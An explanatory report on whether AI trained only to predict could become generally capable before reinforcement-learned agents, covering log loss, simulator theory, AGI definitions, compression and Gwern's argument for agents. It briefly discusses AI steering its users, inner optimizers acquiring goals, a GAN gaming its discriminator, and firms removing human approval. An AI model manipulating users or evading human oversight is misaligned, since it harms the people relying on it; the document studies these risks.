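# Whether AI trained only to predict could become generally capable before AI agents do

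## The question and the terms it depends on

The language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and similar products acquire most of their knowledge by learning to predict the next piece of a text. Developers train models for images, sound and video in closely related ways. This training includes no instruction to achieve anything in the world. For much of the field's history, though, researchers pictured a generally intelligent machine as an agent, meaning a system that chooses actions over many steps to bring about some outcome. Large predictive models became a second candidate, and researchers have argued since about which would become broadly capable first.

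Some people expect prediction alone to produce general capability before anyone builds a capable agent. Others think an AI has to learn by acting to become generally capable. A third group accepts that predictors could become generally capable but doubts that it matters much which comes first, since people will turn a useful predictor into an agent almost immediately.

The question matters most for AI risk. A system that seeks no power can still do a lot of harm, as Carlsmith argued in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), but that harm is limited by the power it already has, and it will not resist people's attempts to stop it. If the first generally capable systems have no goals, people would have powerful tools for a while without facing a capable adversary. They might use those tools to guard against dangerous agents built later. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer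 scientist Yoshua Bengio, wants to build a goal-free predictor that estimates whether an agent's proposed action would cause harm.

The order also affects how soon general capability might arrive. If prediction is enough, more data and computing power bring it closer by themselves. Otherwise, developers also have to build environments where a system can practise acting and ways to score its performance, and forecasts have to allow for that work. Carlsmith lists translation, protein classification and the prediction of human responses as useful tasks that seem to need no planning toward goals, at least at 2021 levels of performance. He also thinks many of the tasks people want done would benefit from such planning, so a system without it might leave some of the most valuable work undone.

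### Learning to predict

Take the sentence "Thanks for all the fish", whose last word Wollowski (2024), in *Transformers*, uses to show what a language model computes. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words; here each word can count as one token. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training program then looks up the token that really came next and computes the log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. A confident correct forecast costs almost nothing and a confident wrong one costs a great deal. With invented probabilities, the sum goes like this:

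| Text so far | Next token | Probability given to it | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thanks | for | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| Thanks for | all | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| Thanks for all | the | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| Thanks for all the | fish | 0.02 | 3.91 |

The average loss on this sentence is 2.08. Its exponential, called the perplexity, is about 8, which means the model's predictions were about as uncertain as an even choice among eight tokens.

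The program then works out which small change to each of the model's parameters, often billions of them, would lower the loss, and makes all those changes together. This is called gradient descent. The probability of "fish" after "Thanks for all the" goes up a little, so the combined probability of all other words must go down by the same amount. Training lowers the average loss over the entire training set (Hashimoto, 2024). Nobody has to label the data, because the right answer is the word that occurs in the text, which is why the method is called self-supervised (Vassar College teaching slides, 2025).

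A model minimises its expected log loss by reporting the true frequency of each token. Suppose "fish" follows those four words 2 per cent of the time. If a model gives "fish" probability q, and all other tokens are counted together, its expected loss is −0.02 ln q − 0.98 ln(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 0.02. Log loss gives no extra reward for predicting a continuation that is nicer or that leads to a particular outcome.

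In *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's outline of its design, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue that a classifier trained on plain log likelihood has no goal, because its objective follows from making observations. Giving one class double weight introduces a preference. In their example, doubling the weight on "fish" moves the best forecast from 2 per cent to about 3.9 per cent. They count somebody's choice to favour "fish" over the alternatives as a goal entering the system.

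### Learning by reward

Reinforcement learning trains a system on the results of its actions, without a text that supplies the right answer. After each action, the environment returns an observation and a number called the reward, and training changes the system so that it collects more reward. The system picks actions using its policy, which assigns a probability to each possible action given everything that has happened so far.

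Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, illustrate the set-up with a game. The player guesses how many of two tossed 50-cent coins will land heads, and wins both coins if the guess is correct. Suppose the policy starts by guessing 0, 1 and 2 equally often. A simple update raises the probability of each action in proportion to the reward that followed it. With fair coins, a guess of 1 wins half the time and each of the other guesses wins a quarter of the time, so over many rounds the policy drifts toward always guessing 1.

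Given the same coins, a predictor would settle on reporting probabilities of a quarter, a half and a quarter, because that minimizes its loss. The learner trained on reward drops these accurate probabilities and keeps the action that gets the most reward.

Unlike the coins, most environments of interest respond to what the player does. Legg and Hutter's other toy example, a playground slide, has this property. In the first round, resting at the bottom earns 1/32 and climbing earns nothing, but a player who has climbed earns 1/4 for sliding down in the second round. A learner that maximizes only its next reward will always rest. To do well, it has to give up a small reward now for a larger one later. Training by reward can teach this directly, while next-token training teaches it, if at all, through texts in which people make such choices.

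### From base model to assistant

The first and broadest stage of training a large language model is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The resulting model, before any further training as an assistant, reasoner or agent, is called a base model. A base model continues the text it is given, so it may respond to a question with an answer or with more questions, since the training data also contains lists of questions.

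Developers turn a next-token predictor into an assistant in several steps. They train it on example conversations, which is still next-token prediction, but on text chosen to show the behaviour they want. They also collect judgments of which of two answers is better and train the model to produce answers like the preferred ones. More recently, they have added reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics and programming, where the model writes out a chain of thought before it answers. Finally, they may put the model inside a scaffold, which is ordinary software that calls the model repeatedly and gives it memory and tools.

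Post-training is all the training done after pretraining, and its share of training is growing. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an account of that year's International AI Safety Report, describes improvements in capability as coming increasingly from post-training. Because an assistant in 2026 is trained partly by prediction and partly by reward, its successes do not by themselves show what prediction can do. Base models, which have had no post-training, are a cleaner test, but the public rarely sees them.

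### Three meanings of "agentic"

People call a system agentic because of how developers trained it, because of what it can do in the world, or because it pursues goals. A system can easily meet one of these criteria without meeting the others. For example, a base model can do a great deal if its scaffold connects it to email and a web browser, even though it was never trained with reinforcement learning. A model trained for months with reinforcement learning on mathematics can do very little if it has only a text box. In both cases, knowing how the system was trained and what it can do doesn't settle whether it pursues goals.

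Carlsmith defines agentic planning as making and carrying out plans to reach an objective, guided by a model of the world. The system's internal mechanism can vary, as long as it comes close to using that model to choose actions that lead to outcomes it rates highly. The match must be close enough that we can predict the system's behaviour by assuming it works this way. The system need not maximise anything, have long-term aims, or plan all the time. AlphaGo counts, as does MuZero, which learns a model of a game to plan its moves, but thermostats and forest fires do not. Carlsmith leaves open whether AlphaStar, which plays StarCraft using flexible long-range strategies, counts.

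This definition is hard to apply to language models, as Carlsmith recognized when GPT-3 was the leading example. A model that writes an excellent business plan on request does not meet it, because the model did not choose the words to promote an objective of its own. But a model could be doing something like agentic planning while it generates text, and the text might not show it.

Fornasiere and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree, resting on three things:

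- affordances, the range of actions open to the system (a scale can only display weights, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code);
- goal-directedness, the capacity to prefer one outcome over another, all else being equal;
- intelligence, the efficient acquisition and use of knowledge, including memory and reasoning.

A system is agentic to the extent that it scores high on all three, and taking any one away should remove much of the danger. LawZero plans to keep the intelligence and limit the other two.

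The definitions differ on how agentic an oracle, a system that can only answer questions, can be. Carlsmith does not require any particular set of opportunities to act, so by his definition an oracle can be a full agentic planner. For Fornasiere and colleagues, its narrow affordances make it less agentic. Carlsmith's definition is more useful for judging whether a predictor has acquired goals, because an oracle that shapes its answers to steer its users is a concern even if it can only output text. Fornasiere and colleagues' definition is better for judging a whole deployed product, where someone has decided how many tools to attach.

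Fornasiere and colleagues also apply their scheme to language models. In their view, a model trained to match the distribution of human text is not goal-directed as a predictive model, but a scaffold, instruction tuning or reinforcement learning can easily make it goal-directed. Even plain sampling often produces agentic behaviour, because the model imitates text written by people, who are agents. The account of predictors as simulators starts from this observation.

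A predictor is a model trained only to give accurate probabilities for missing or future data. Whether a system is an agent depends on how it chooses what to do, not on how it was trained, so a predictor could also be an agent. Much of the dispute is about how likely that is.

### What counts as generally capable

Whether a predictor can be the first generally capable system also depends on how general capability is measured, and some measures nearly settle the question before anyone looks at the evidence.

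Legg and Hutter reviewed definitions of intelligence from psychology and condensed them into one: an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, the sum runs over all computable environments μ whose total reward cannot exceed 1, and V is the agent's expected total reward in each. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low because it collects reward in one complicated environment and almost nowhere else. Nobody can compute the score exactly, since K is uncomputable.

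A bare predictor has no score on this measure until someone adds a rule that turns its probabilities into actions. With the rule "output the most likely answer", it would do well wherever correct forecasts are rewarded. In the playground slide example, it would also need something that picks climbing. A high total score therefore requires choosing actions for their consequences across many kinds of situations, which is what agents do. Legg and Hutter considered intelligence without any objective, but set it aside as unobservable and of no practical consequence. That was reasonable in 2007, but it is hard to maintain now that people can read a base model's predictions and use them.

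Legg later co-wrote a framework that supports the opposite view. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) introduced the "Levels of AGI" (artificial general intelligence), which classify systems by what they can do, regardless of the process behind it. Performance runs from "Emerging" (equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human) through "Competent" (at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults) to "Superhuman". A system is general if it reaches its level on most cognitive tasks; physical tasks are optional. Autonomy has its own scale, from no AI through tool, consultant, collaborator and expert to fully autonomous agent. Greater capability makes higher autonomy possible but doesn't require it, so people might build an AGI and choose not to let it run on its own.

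Under this framework, a system that only answers when spoken to could be a Competent AGI. However, Morris and colleagues require some metacognitive abilities, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, and a model that stops learning when training ends may or may not have enough of these. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Legg and Hutter, uses the Competent level as its definition of AGI and the Legg–Hutter score as the theoretical basis for it. The report adds that the ideal agent in that theory is a learning algorithm, so it is fairer to compare it with a model's architecture and training procedure than with the finished model.

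OpenAI's charter ties AGI most closely to agency. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Because this definition requires autonomy, a predictor without it cannot be AGI, however much it knows.

Metaculus' *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) shows how a single criterion can do something similar. It is a question on a forecasting site, and it resolves when one unified system meets four conditions:

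- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, a contest for chatbots;
- score 90 per cent or more on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what an ambiguous pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile on SAT mathematics from images of the exam pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data;
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms on the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

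A pure predictor could in principle pass everything on that list except the game, which requires learning through play. The question was still open in 2025, when the median forecast was 16 April 2027 and the middle half of the probability ran from January 2026 to May 2030. There is no sign that Metaculus has resolved it since. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, a personal blog post, attributes the delay to Montezuma's Revenge and says GPT-3 and Agent57 effectively settled the question in 2020. But the question requires a single system, and these were separate ones, a text predictor and a reinforcement learner for Atari games.

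The release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 showed how much the choice of definition matters. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, agreed. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test, and no generally accepted test exists. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) had already tested a similar claim against five families of definition. The claim was that current generative systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. It held only under the performance-based family. It did not hold under three others, and the economic family gave no verdict without evidence that machines were replacing labour. He chose and scored the definitions himself, using evidence from 2024 and 2025,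 so the tally is one reader's judgment, but the definitions differ enough that they are unlikely to agree.

ARC-AGI-3, one of the tests people now apply to such models, requires them to act throughout. It drops a system into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, and the system has to explore, work out the goal and reach it. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the standard set-up, which according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lets a model carry forward notes it selects. AGI Society reports that the same model, with its parameters unchanged, scored 99.9 per cent when an adapter preserved its reasoning between requests. What a system can do as an agent depends heavily on the software around it, which makes it harder to date the first capable agent.

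The most workable standard for comparing predictors with agents is competence across most kinds of intellectual work, because a stricter standard would decide the question in favor of one side by definition. This standard leaves open how much autonomy is required, so this report states the amount wherever a conclusion depends on it.

### The claims to test

Writers on this subject often defend one claim with evidence for another. It helps to pull three of them apart.

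1. Prediction suffices: a feasible amount of training on prediction alone can produce general capability.
2. Prediction gets there first: a system that owes its abilities to prediction reaches general capability before any system that depends on learning by acting.
3. The result stays non-agentic: such a system does not plan in pursuit of objectives of its own, even when it is very capable.

Training only to predict must be sufficient for general capability if it is to get there first, but it could be sufficient and still come second. Reinforcement learning might reach the same abilities with less data or money, and developers would then choose it. What base models can do is the best evidence about whether prediction is sufficient. The best evidence about which comes first is the historical record, together with an account of how much each kind of training contributed.

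Whether the model stays non-agentic is a separate question, because the other two claims could be true even if it doesn't. A model could learn to plan from millions of texts by people who plan, in which case its goals would have come from prediction itself. Or a developer could connect the model to a scaffold within a week of finishing it. That model might have no goals of its own, but the resulting product could still behave like an agent.

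## The case that predictors come first

The argument began as a remark about GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in 2019. In *Implications of GPT-2* (2019), the pseudonymous forum writer Gurkenglas suggested having a later model of this kind write one half of a Turing test transcript while a human judge wrote the other. If the judge couldn't tell the model from a person, people could put it to work immediately. Gurkenglas wanted it to imitate a hierarchy of AI safety researchers, each able to pass parts of a question to other imitated researchers. Generating text takes much less computing power than training the model, so anyone who had trained one could run many of these imitations. Gurkenglas added that this route to superintelligence "doesn't automatically run into utility maximizers", meaning agents that always choose the action that scores highest on some fixed measure.

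Readers asked why predicting text should require intelligence. Gurkenglas replied that some of the writing on the internet is intelligent, and that a model will predict a speaker's next words better if it can tell how intelligent the speaker is. A weak model that has picked up on a clever speaker will produce buzzwords, while a strong enough one will produce something clever, because that is what the speaker would say next. One sceptic expected GPT-2 to fail at least a fifth of the time on simple formal problems, such as finding the median of [9,2,1,6,8]. That was a fair doubt about GPT-2, but a year later GPT-3 could do some arithmetic without being trained specifically for it.

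### What falling loss requires

Another pseudonymous writer, janus, who then worked at the AI safety company Conjecture, made the argument most fully in *Simulators* (2022). There, janus asked what a language model would have to learn for its loss on unseen text to keep falling.

A model makes its first gains easily, by learning which words are common and how sentences fit together. Part of the remaining loss then comes from words that depend on harder things, such as the result of a sum, the name of the murderer at the end of a detective story or the next step of a proof. Memorising the training texts doesn't help the model predict such words in new texts. To improve, it has to get better at arithmetic, weighing evidence and proving things, or find shortcuts that work about as well. In the limit, janus argued, the model would have to master every regularity that shows up in text. That would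 take common sense, planning toward goals and the use of everything people have written down.

Few people had asked this question before GPT-3. As an example, janus cites *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling*, a 2016 Google Brain paper that presented better language models mainly as a way to improve tasks like speech recognition and translation. Steven Byrnes was an exception. His early posts on self-supervised learning explored the idea that a model could reach general intelligence by minimising its prediction loss on giant collections of human-made data.

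The argument also depends on the model learning something that carries over to new situations, which janus argues for by analogy with physics. A learner with unlimited records of what happened from every possible starting point could predict by counting outcomes. But real records cover few starting points, and a learner with limited memory does better to find the laws behind them, which also apply to unrecorded cases. Similarly, janus expects a model trained on varied text to learn general rules that let it continue prompts unlike anything in its training data.

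### Simulators and simulacra

To generate text with a predictor, software draws a token from the predicted probabilities, adds it to the prompt and runs the model again. Repeating this produces a conversation, a story or a piece of code. In janus's terms, the trained model is the simulator, and the characters and processes that appear in the text are simulacra. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule, illustrates the difference. Some patterns, called gliders, travel across the grid, but the rule that produces this movement has no direction of its own.

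A model continuing a detective story will write the murderer's plans as readily as the detective's. Either character may pursue a goal skilfully for several pages and then disappear when the chapter ends. Because of this, janus thinks people should look for goals in the simulacra (the characters) and shouldn't assume that the simulator (the model) shares them.

The *prediction orthogonality thesis* is janus's general version of this point. A model trained to predict can simulate agents with any objective and any degree of skill, up to the limit of the model's own power. For example, a model that predicts chess games very well should still blunder when it continues a game between beginners. A model can therefore get better at prediction, including predicting confused people, bad plans and the weather, without becoming a better agent.

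The thesis applies only to a model that has really learned to predict, which janus calls an inner-aligned model. Training might instead produce a model with some other objective that happens to yield good predictions during training, and *Simulators* leaves open how likely that is.

### Why log loss gives no reward for steering

janus uses "GPT" to mean any transformer trained on next-token prediction. Pretraining doesn't reward such a model for making text easier to predict, improving itself or avoiding being shut down. The training text already exists, so the probability the model gives to a word doesn't change the text that follows. Some people describe GPT as an agent that wants to predict text accurately, but such an agent should try to do all three, since they would help it predict.

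In another way to train image generators, the model does control what its trainer sees. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, has one network that makes pictures and a second that is trained to tell them from real ones. One such generator, trained on anime characters, always drew them in poses that hid their hands. Hands are hard to draw, so hiding them made the pictures harder to identify as fakes. A next-token predictor can't avoid difficult content this way, because if the training text describes a hand, the model is penalized for predicting the description badly.

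Gurkenglas defended a similar position in 2019. A commenter worried that a very capable model might output something that led people to run it many more times on easy inputs. Gurkenglas answered that the loss exists only during training, where the model's predictions don't affect which example comes next, so a model that sacrificed accuracy for influence would score worse. The commenter then decided the worry was really about *inner optimizers*, meaning goals that a model acquires by accident while learning to predict. Log loss doesn't reward such goals, but that doesn't prove they never appear.

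In a transformer, later predictions use internal results that the model computed at earlier tokens, so training also shapes those results to help with tokens further ahead. In a footnote, janus concedes this qualification, and the alignment researcher Alex Turner pressed it in a comment. The model can thus learn to prepare for later tokens, but it still can't change them during pretraining, which is what matters for the argument about steering.

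### Why the older labels fit badly

Before GPT-3, writers on AI risk sorted advanced systems by how people would use them and what they would aim at. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), for instance, has a chapter on oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools. According to janus, none of the usual categories suited GPT.

The word "agent" fits AlphaGo because the trained network is also the thing trying to win. GPT's network is distinct from the characters it produces, since it can produce several with conflicting aims in a single scene. The philosopher David Chalmers, whom janus quotes, compared GPT-3 to a chameleon that can take the shape of many agents, or an engine that could drive them.

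A predictor's training rewards realistic text, so when people would probably get a question wrong, the best prediction is a wrong answer. This makes "oracle" a misleading name, since it suggests a system optimised to give true answers. One user got a correct answer from GPT-3 after changing the prompt to tell it to simulate a "supersmart version of itself". Scott Alexander retold this story on his blog Astral Codex Ten and explained that the first prompt had asked GPT-3 to continue a text about the question, while the second had asked it to continue a text about a smart AI answering it. "Tool" is also misleading, because a tool is built for a particular task and GPT was trained on text about nearly everything.

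These distinctions affect how people measure progress, because any test of a base model measures only one simulacrum, produced by one prompt, and a better prompt may get a higher score. On this view, the benchmark scores of 2022 understated how close predictors were to general capability. The reasoning is sound up to a point, but it makes that claim hard to refute, because its defenders can always blame a failure on the prompt.

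Alexander extended the account to ChatGPT. He thought training on human ratings had left GPT a simulator and taught it to simulate one character, a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. He considered a pure predictor unusually non-agentic. A person asked to predict the text of a manuscript in an Oxford library might phone the librarian, while GPT would just predict. But he thought a predictor could still be dangerous if someone asked it for the best possible way to obtain paperclips, because it might then simulate an agent that cares only about paperclips.

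### Feedback per episode

The argument so far is that prediction could be enough for general capability and that the resulting system might have no goals. Showing that predictors come first also requires showing that prediction is the more efficient way to learn. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's AI chief, gave the best-known version of that idea in 2016. As Synced (2019) reported, he compared intelligence to a cake whose bulk is unsupervised learning. Supervised learning, in which people label the data, is the icing, and reinforcement learning is the cherry. In 2019 he changed "unsupervised" to "self-supervised".

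In his lecture *A Path Towards Human-Level AI* (2022), LeCun gave numbers for his cake analogy, comparing how much information different kinds of learners get from their samples. A reinforcement learner gets a few bits from some of its samples, a supervised learner gets between 10 and 10,000 bits per sample, and a self-supervised learner that predicts the next frames of a video gets millions.

A model gets more information from seeing the right word than from learning only whether its guess was correct. Suppose it gives "fish" a probability of 2 per cent in the sentence "Thanks for all the fish". Reading the word gives it −log₂ 0.02, or about 5.6 bits. If it instead has to guess the word and is told only whether it was right, it will be wrong 98 per cent of the time, and each wrong guess rules out very little. On average it gets −0.02 log₂ 0.02 − 0.98 log₂ 0.98 bits, which is about 0.14,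 or a fortieth as much. Pass-or-fail feedback averages at most one bit per guess, and reaches that only when the learner succeeds half the time.

A language model also has to write out a whole attempt to earn that bit. Toby Ord, of the University of Oxford, estimated what this costs in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). His figures are rough ceilings on what a model could learn from each token it processes:

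| Stage of training | Most information per token |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, at the very start | 16 bits |
| Pretraining, once the model knows how common each token is | 11 bits |
| Pretraining, for most of the run | about 3 bits |
| Reinforcement learning, 10,000-token attempts | 0.0001 bits |
| Reinforcement learning, million-token attempts | 0.000001 bits |

Ord estimates the overall drop at between a thousandfold and a millionfold. Longer tasks increase the drop because the model still gets only one result at the end, so an agent that practised month-long projects would receive about one bit a month.

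Reinforcement learning has nonetheless produced impressive results, though Ord's best guess is that it gives depth without much breadth. DeepMind's early agents became superhuman at Go or at particular Atari games, but training on one Atari game usually made it harder to learn another, and a superhuman Go agent couldn't play noughts and crosses against a child. AlphaStar's skill was likewise limited to StarCraft. Next-token prediction, by contrast, covers every subject people have written about, and GPT-3 could write in almost any genre.

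Ord notes that these numbers are upper limits, so a model may learn less, and that developers can raise the limits somewhat by giving partial credit. He adds that some bits are more valuable than others. Whether a program works is always relevant to someone who wants a working program, unlike the exact wording of a hasty internet comment, which is hardly relevant to anything. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* uses OpenAI's benchmark data to estimate that it typically takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the gain from letting a model use 100 times more computing power when it answers. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) calls the data behind that estimate thin.

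The difference in value is large. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post by a researcher who had at first agreed with Ord, points out that reinforcement learning often brings strong gains within ten training steps, far faster than pretraining could. If only the number of bits mattered, training a model to predict its own successful attempts token by token should work better than reinforcement learning, but in practice it works less well. The post's explanation is that the single bit from a reward is entirely about success, while nearly all the bits in next-token prediction are about details that don't affect it.

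The same post accepts that reinforcement learning provides too little information to teach a model language from scratch, and that it works only on a base model that already succeeds some of the time. To make sure the base model does, developers add an intermediate stage of predictive training on examples of the behaviour they want. The efficiency argument therefore gives good reason to expect broad knowledge to come from prediction, but much less reason to expect a predictor to become generally capable before someone adds reinforcement learning, since a small amount of it can make a large difference.

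LeCun still believes that most learning comes from prediction, but he doesn't think today's language models will become generally capable. In his slides for *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), he says that generative prediction works only for text and other discrete data. A video model that has to commit to one future predicts a blurry average of all the plausible ones, and a model that has to predict every pixel uses capacity on details nobody can foresee. Many of the "millions of bits" in a video are such details. LeCun wants systems to predict abstract descriptions of what happens next and to plan with them. His company AMI is now building such systems, and in the podcast *EP20* he explains why he considers scaling language models a dead end.

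### Prediction as compression

A second line of support comes from information theory, where good prediction and good compression are the same thing. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss et al., 2023) explains the connection through arithmetic coding, a standard method that turns any predictor into a compressor.

The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible next tokens in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the part for the token that actually comes next, divides that part the same way for the following token, and continues to the end of the text. Then it stores a binary number inside the final interval. A likely token shrinks the interval only slightly, so it adds few bits. With the probabilities from the earlier log-loss example, the words "for all the fish" end in an interval 0.00024 wide and take about 12 bits, plus one or two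 for rounding, compared with 128 in an ordinary text file. Anyone with the same model can reverse the steps and recover the exact words.

Those 12 bits are the total log loss on the four words, in base 2. Lowering a language model's loss therefore shortens the compressed files it could produce, so training it to predict the next token also trains it to compress text.

In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor on this basis. It combines the forecasts of every possible program *q*, giving a program of length ℓ(*q*) bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ(*q*)), so that simple explanations count for more. For any text *x*, its loss obeys

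−log₂ S(*x*) ≤ −log₂ *q*(*x*) + ℓ(*q*)

The total loss of Solomonoff's ideal predictor exceeds that of any program by no more than the program's length in bits. If a million-bit program predicted human writing very well, the ideal predictor's total loss would be at most a million bits higher, however much writing there was. Over a trillion words, that is at most a millionth of a bit per word. Since some programs can reason, the ideal predictor must eventually predict about as well as a reasoner would.

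This strongly supports the idea that prediction is enough in principle. However, nobody can run every possible program, and the theorem doesn't show that gradient descent on a network of fixed size will find the one that reasons. A model can also reach an excellent average loss without learning rare skills. If a skill affects one token in 100,000 and would lower the loss on those tokens by 5, learning it would improve the average by only 0.00005.

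Experiments with real models have given mixed results. Delétang and colleagues tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model trained mainly on text. It compressed small greyscale patches of photographs to 43.4 per cent of their original size and recorded speech to 16.4 per cent. PNG, a format made for images, compressed the patches to 58.5 per cent, and FLAC, a format made for audio, compressed the speech to 30.3 per cent. Some of what Chinchilla had learned from text helped it compress quite different data.

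These percentages leave out the size of the model. Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9 per cent of its size, but the parameters take up 14 gigabytes, so with them included the result is 14 times larger than the original. Counting the short training program instead of the parameters gives large networks a better result, but the sender and receiver would then both have to train the model. A small transformer trained only on Wikipedia reached 17.7 per cent with its parameters counted, but it was useless on other data and more than doubled the size of the images, so compressing one source well doesn't guarantee general ability.

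Later theory covers learners with limited computing power more fully. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) proves that next-token training can produce a network whose output no test of limited complexity can distinguish from real text over stretches of a chosen length. It also bounds the size of network required. This answers the objection that predicting one word at a time can teach only short-range patterns. However, the proof guarantees only that the output resembles the training text, not that the network will succeed at tasks that don't appear in that text.

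Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that a learner with limited computing power can even discover structure that the process behind its data didn't contain. A learner with unlimited computing power could predict the Game of Life by applying its short rule repeatedly. A limited learner does better to learn about objects such as gliders and how they move, which takes a more complicated program than the rule itself. *Epiplexity* is their measure of how much structure a limited learner can extract from data, excluding what looks random to it. They use it to explain why training on text transfers more broadly than training on images. Epiplexity depends on the learner and on the order of the data, and they warn that a high value doesn't guarantee success on any particular new task.

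### The intelligence forklift

The computer scientist Boaz Barak makes a version of the argument that allows for people building agents. In *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"* (2023), he compares intelligence with physical strength. The strength athlete Olga Liashchuk can carry a 300-kilogram yoke for 24 metres in under 20 seconds. Barak can't, but he is stronger than she is when he drives a forklift. The strength belongs to the driver and the machine together, and the machine needs no purpose of its own.

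Barak suggests that GPT models could do the same for intelligence. People can turn almost any question with a digital answer into a request to continue a text. His example is to give a future model all the past year's physics preprints and ask it to predict the next one. A model that could do this well would be extremely intelligent, and a person or an AI agent could use it for any purpose.

In the comments, Barak estimated that pretraining accounted for 99.9 per cent of the computation used to make a model like GPT-3.5, with a light "adapter" on top that made it a chatbot. He argued that training on that scale requires data that already exists, because it would never finish if the model had to act and wait for a reward at every step. He expected people to build useful agents and didn't claim that tools would outcompete them. But he thought that if many agents used the same tool, a world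 of competing agents would be more likely than one dominated by a single AI, though he added that it might not be safer.

Barak's version uses a weaker sense of "predictors come first", in which the first generally capable product could be an agent, as long as it got most of its ability from prediction. That is easier to defend than the claim that a predictor will reach general capability by itself, but it is less reassuring, because people would never have a period with capable tools and no capable agents. The 99.9 per cent figure is also out of date, because developers now spend a larger share of training on later stages. It measures computation rather than ability, and ten steps of reinforcement learning can decide whether a model completes a task even though they take very little computation.

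### Doubts and reassessments

The argument depends on loss continuing to fall, and janus accepted that loss might stop falling before models reached general intelligence. This could happen if the necessary predictions were too hard for any affordable model to learn, or if the remaining errors came from randomness that no model could predict. In 2022, janus had not seen enough evidence of either to dismiss the possibility that prediction could lead to general intelligence.

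Text also leaves out much of what caused it. An email exchange rarely records the writers' moods, the conversation they had at lunch or the reason one of them changed her mind, and many different histories would lead to the same words. A model can spread its probability over the possibilities, which is the right thing for a predictor to do, but it may then never learn what really happened. Human writing also covers only some situations. Several different sets of rules may achieve the same log loss on the existing text but give different predictions for new situations. *Simulators* raises both problems but doesn't solve them.

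Readers have since disagreed about how accurate the simulator account is. In a later review, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, judged its core thesis wrong. He used an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI alignment research. The internet probably contains a list that gives the product of two prime numbers and then the primes. The writer only had to multiply the primes, but a model predicting the list from left to right has to factor the product, which is far harder, so imitating the writer isn't enough to predict the text. Habryka also thought the word "simulator" had misled people into believing that base models couldn't be aware of their own situation, or that language models couldn't become superhuman at various tasks.

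Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that most of the post's claims were correct and, to people who had worked with language models, obvious. To predict what a base model will write, he suggested working out which real-world process most likely produced the text so far, then asking what that process would write next. The rule fails for prime factorization, but he found it a good first approximation. Charlie Steiner separated two ideas that people often confuse. Sampling from GPT is a simulation in which the text changes over time, but this doesn't mean that GPT finds the next word by running a working model of the Earth forward.

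Habryka and Shah ended up closer than they began. Both accepted that we can infer little about the computation inside the network from the training task, and Shah agreed that many readers had drawn conclusions the post didn't support. The simulator account is therefore more useful for predicting what a base model will write than for showing that the model has no goals. Shah also limited his defence to base models, and said that his rule of thumb doesn't work once developers have trained a model on human feedback.

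## The case that general capability needs an agent

The opposing case also predates large language models. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that people could make advanced AI safer by building it as a tool. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driving to the user. Both a tool of this kind and an agent work out which action would score highest, but the tool shows the answer to a person while the agent carries out the action.

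The writer Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay he first posted in 2016 and has updated since GPT-4. He expects agents to beat tools because they are worth more to their owners and because they learn better. Someone could accept that agents are worth more without accepting that they learn better.

### Why owners prefer agents

One of Gwern's commercial examples is high-frequency trading. Suppose a trading decision takes two seconds, one for the software and one for the person who approves it. If the software becomes a hundred times faster, the decision still takes 1.01 seconds, so the firm hasn't quite doubled its speed. Removing the person brings the time down to 0.01 seconds. The faster the software gets, the more speed the firm loses by keeping the person. Gwern argues that at some point the firm is better off replacing them, even with software that is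 worse in other respects.

Gwern also thinks people mostly want outcomes, and want information only as a means to them. A driver who asks for a route, for example, wants to reach the destination. He accepts that laws and the fear of rare disasters may slow the move to agents, but he expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

A firm that wants to replace its traders needs software that can trade. This gives developers a reason to spend money on agents and makes a long period with only tools unlikely, but it doesn't show that agents will become capable first. If training on prediction is the cheapest way to develop the ability that trading requires, a capable predictor could still come first, with the agent soon after.

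### Why agents might learn better

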